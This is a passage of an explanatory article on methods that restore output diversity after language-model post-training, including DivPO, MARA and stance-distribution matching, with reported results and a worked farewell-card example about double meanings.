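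GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. It needs only rewards and probabilities, not a measure of how different the answers are. For tasks without an answer key, the threshold can be set at a high percentile of the rewards in each batch, so the reward model's preferences still determine which answers qualify. If the reward model scored every farewell card with a double meaning just below the threshold, none would get the bonus.

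The method also treats two texts as separate answers even if they differ by only one word. If there were 99 good wordings of a plain card and one of a double-edged card, giving all 100 an equal chance would still produce a plain card 99% of the time.

### Rare good answers over common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DivPO, which keeps the ordinary DPO objective but changes how the training pairs are chosen. A model writes many answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. DPO would usually learn from the best and worst answers, while DivPO pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring answers with the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by a model judge.

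One test asked for a random person's first name, birthplace and job in a fixed format. In 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o used only about 255 first names, 74 cities and 38 jobs. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same task with pairs drawn from its own latest answers, and measured how many different values appeared as a share of the valid answers:

| Model | Different values, average | Answers in a valid format |
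| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| After DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| After DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

In other tests, DivPO made stories 74.6% more diverse and answers to general instructions 46.2% more diverse, without a loss of quality.

DivPO can choose only among answers that the tuned model still writes. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) also collected answers from the base model. They had the tuned model rewrite these answers, kept the rewrites that were safe and followed the instruction, and used them in the preference pairs. They aimed to bring back valid kinds of answer that post-training had pushed out, while keeping its benefits.

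*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* intervenes earlier, by adding descriptions of meaning to the pretraining documents. Post-training then preserves the model's ability to produce the full range of descriptions. The paper attributes the collapse to SFT on narrow data and finds that larger models lose more range. Larger models also gain more from Verbalized Sampling, which is compatible with this finding if much of the range they lose is hidden.

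### Choosing the mix of stances

The other methods let the reward, the starting model or a measure of rarity determine the mix of answers. In stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues have the developer choose it. Let q be the chosen mix, such as half for each side of a question, and p the mix that the model produces. Training adds another penalty, with weight κ, to the usual objective:

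E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) − κ · KL(p, q)

Suppose ordinary tuning would produce an 88:12 split between two stances and the target is 50:50. If κ equals β, the best possible model has a 73:27 split, and a larger κ brings it closer to the target. Weakening the penalty on drift can't by itself eliminate a stance that the target includes.

The researchers prove that the extra penalty changes only how often each stance appears. Within a stance, the model keeps the same distribution of answers that ordinary RLHF would give it. A model could therefore argue both sides of a question equally often and still phrase each argument in one fixed way.

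One model judge identifies the prompts that involve the chosen value, and another rates the stance of each answer. The method then matches the mix of stances to the target across all those prompts, so the model can still give the same answer when a question is repeated. In two preliminary experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised the reward on one value while moving the stances on another closer to the target.

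### New names, same emotional arc

A model's output can score higher on diversity metrics and still seem repetitive to readers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined two deeper features of stories, how they open and how their emotions develop. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data. Its abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

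The finding is plausible given how these methods work. If training rewards uncommon words, a model can rename Elara to Ottoline and move the story from a lighthouse to a cheese shop, but still begin every story with the weather and end it with quiet acceptance. Embeddings capture more than word counts do, but two stories with the same emotional arc can still have dissimilar embeddings because their settings differ. A developer who wanted varied arcs would probably have to measure arcs during training.

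### Five farewell cards or one with two meanings

Someone who uses Verbalized Sampling to write a farewell card for a difficult colleague might get three warm messages and two cold ones. The messages vary, but none of them would read as praise to the colleague and as relief at the departure to the rest of the office.

Some diversity rewards could even work against the double-edged card. Several methods score an answer by its average distance from the others, including one that Albalak and colleagues trained for comparison. For example, a set might contain four identical warm cards, four identical cold ones and one that can be read either way. If the warm and cold cards' embeddings are at right angles and the double-edged card's lies halfway between them, its average distance from the other eight is 0.29, while each one-sided card's is 0.54. If all nine were equally good, the reward would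 favour the cards with one meaning. Real embeddings may not be this tidy, but such a reward doesn't measure how many ways a single text can be read.

Variety can still help a writer who is willing to choose among drafts. If 2% of a model's drafts have a good second meaning, a batch of ten has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. If a wider range raised the share to 15%, the chance would be about 80%. But somebody has to spot the right draft, and a reward model that scores plain cards higher would reject it.

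The reported gains from Verbalized Sampling, Soft Preference Learning and DivPO are in how much answers differ from one another. The closest test of double meaning is Zhang and colleagues' joke task, which took its topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes, a genre full of puns. People rated how different the jokes were and a model judged how funny they were, but nobody counted how many had a second meaning.

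The experiments with *Dixit* and *The Chameleon* came closer to testing wording left open to interpretation, but they changed the prompt or the model's internal activity, not its training. In one training method, clarifying questions were judged by the conversation that followed. This made models better at handling other people's ambiguous requests, which is a different skill from writing an ambiguous sentence on purpose.
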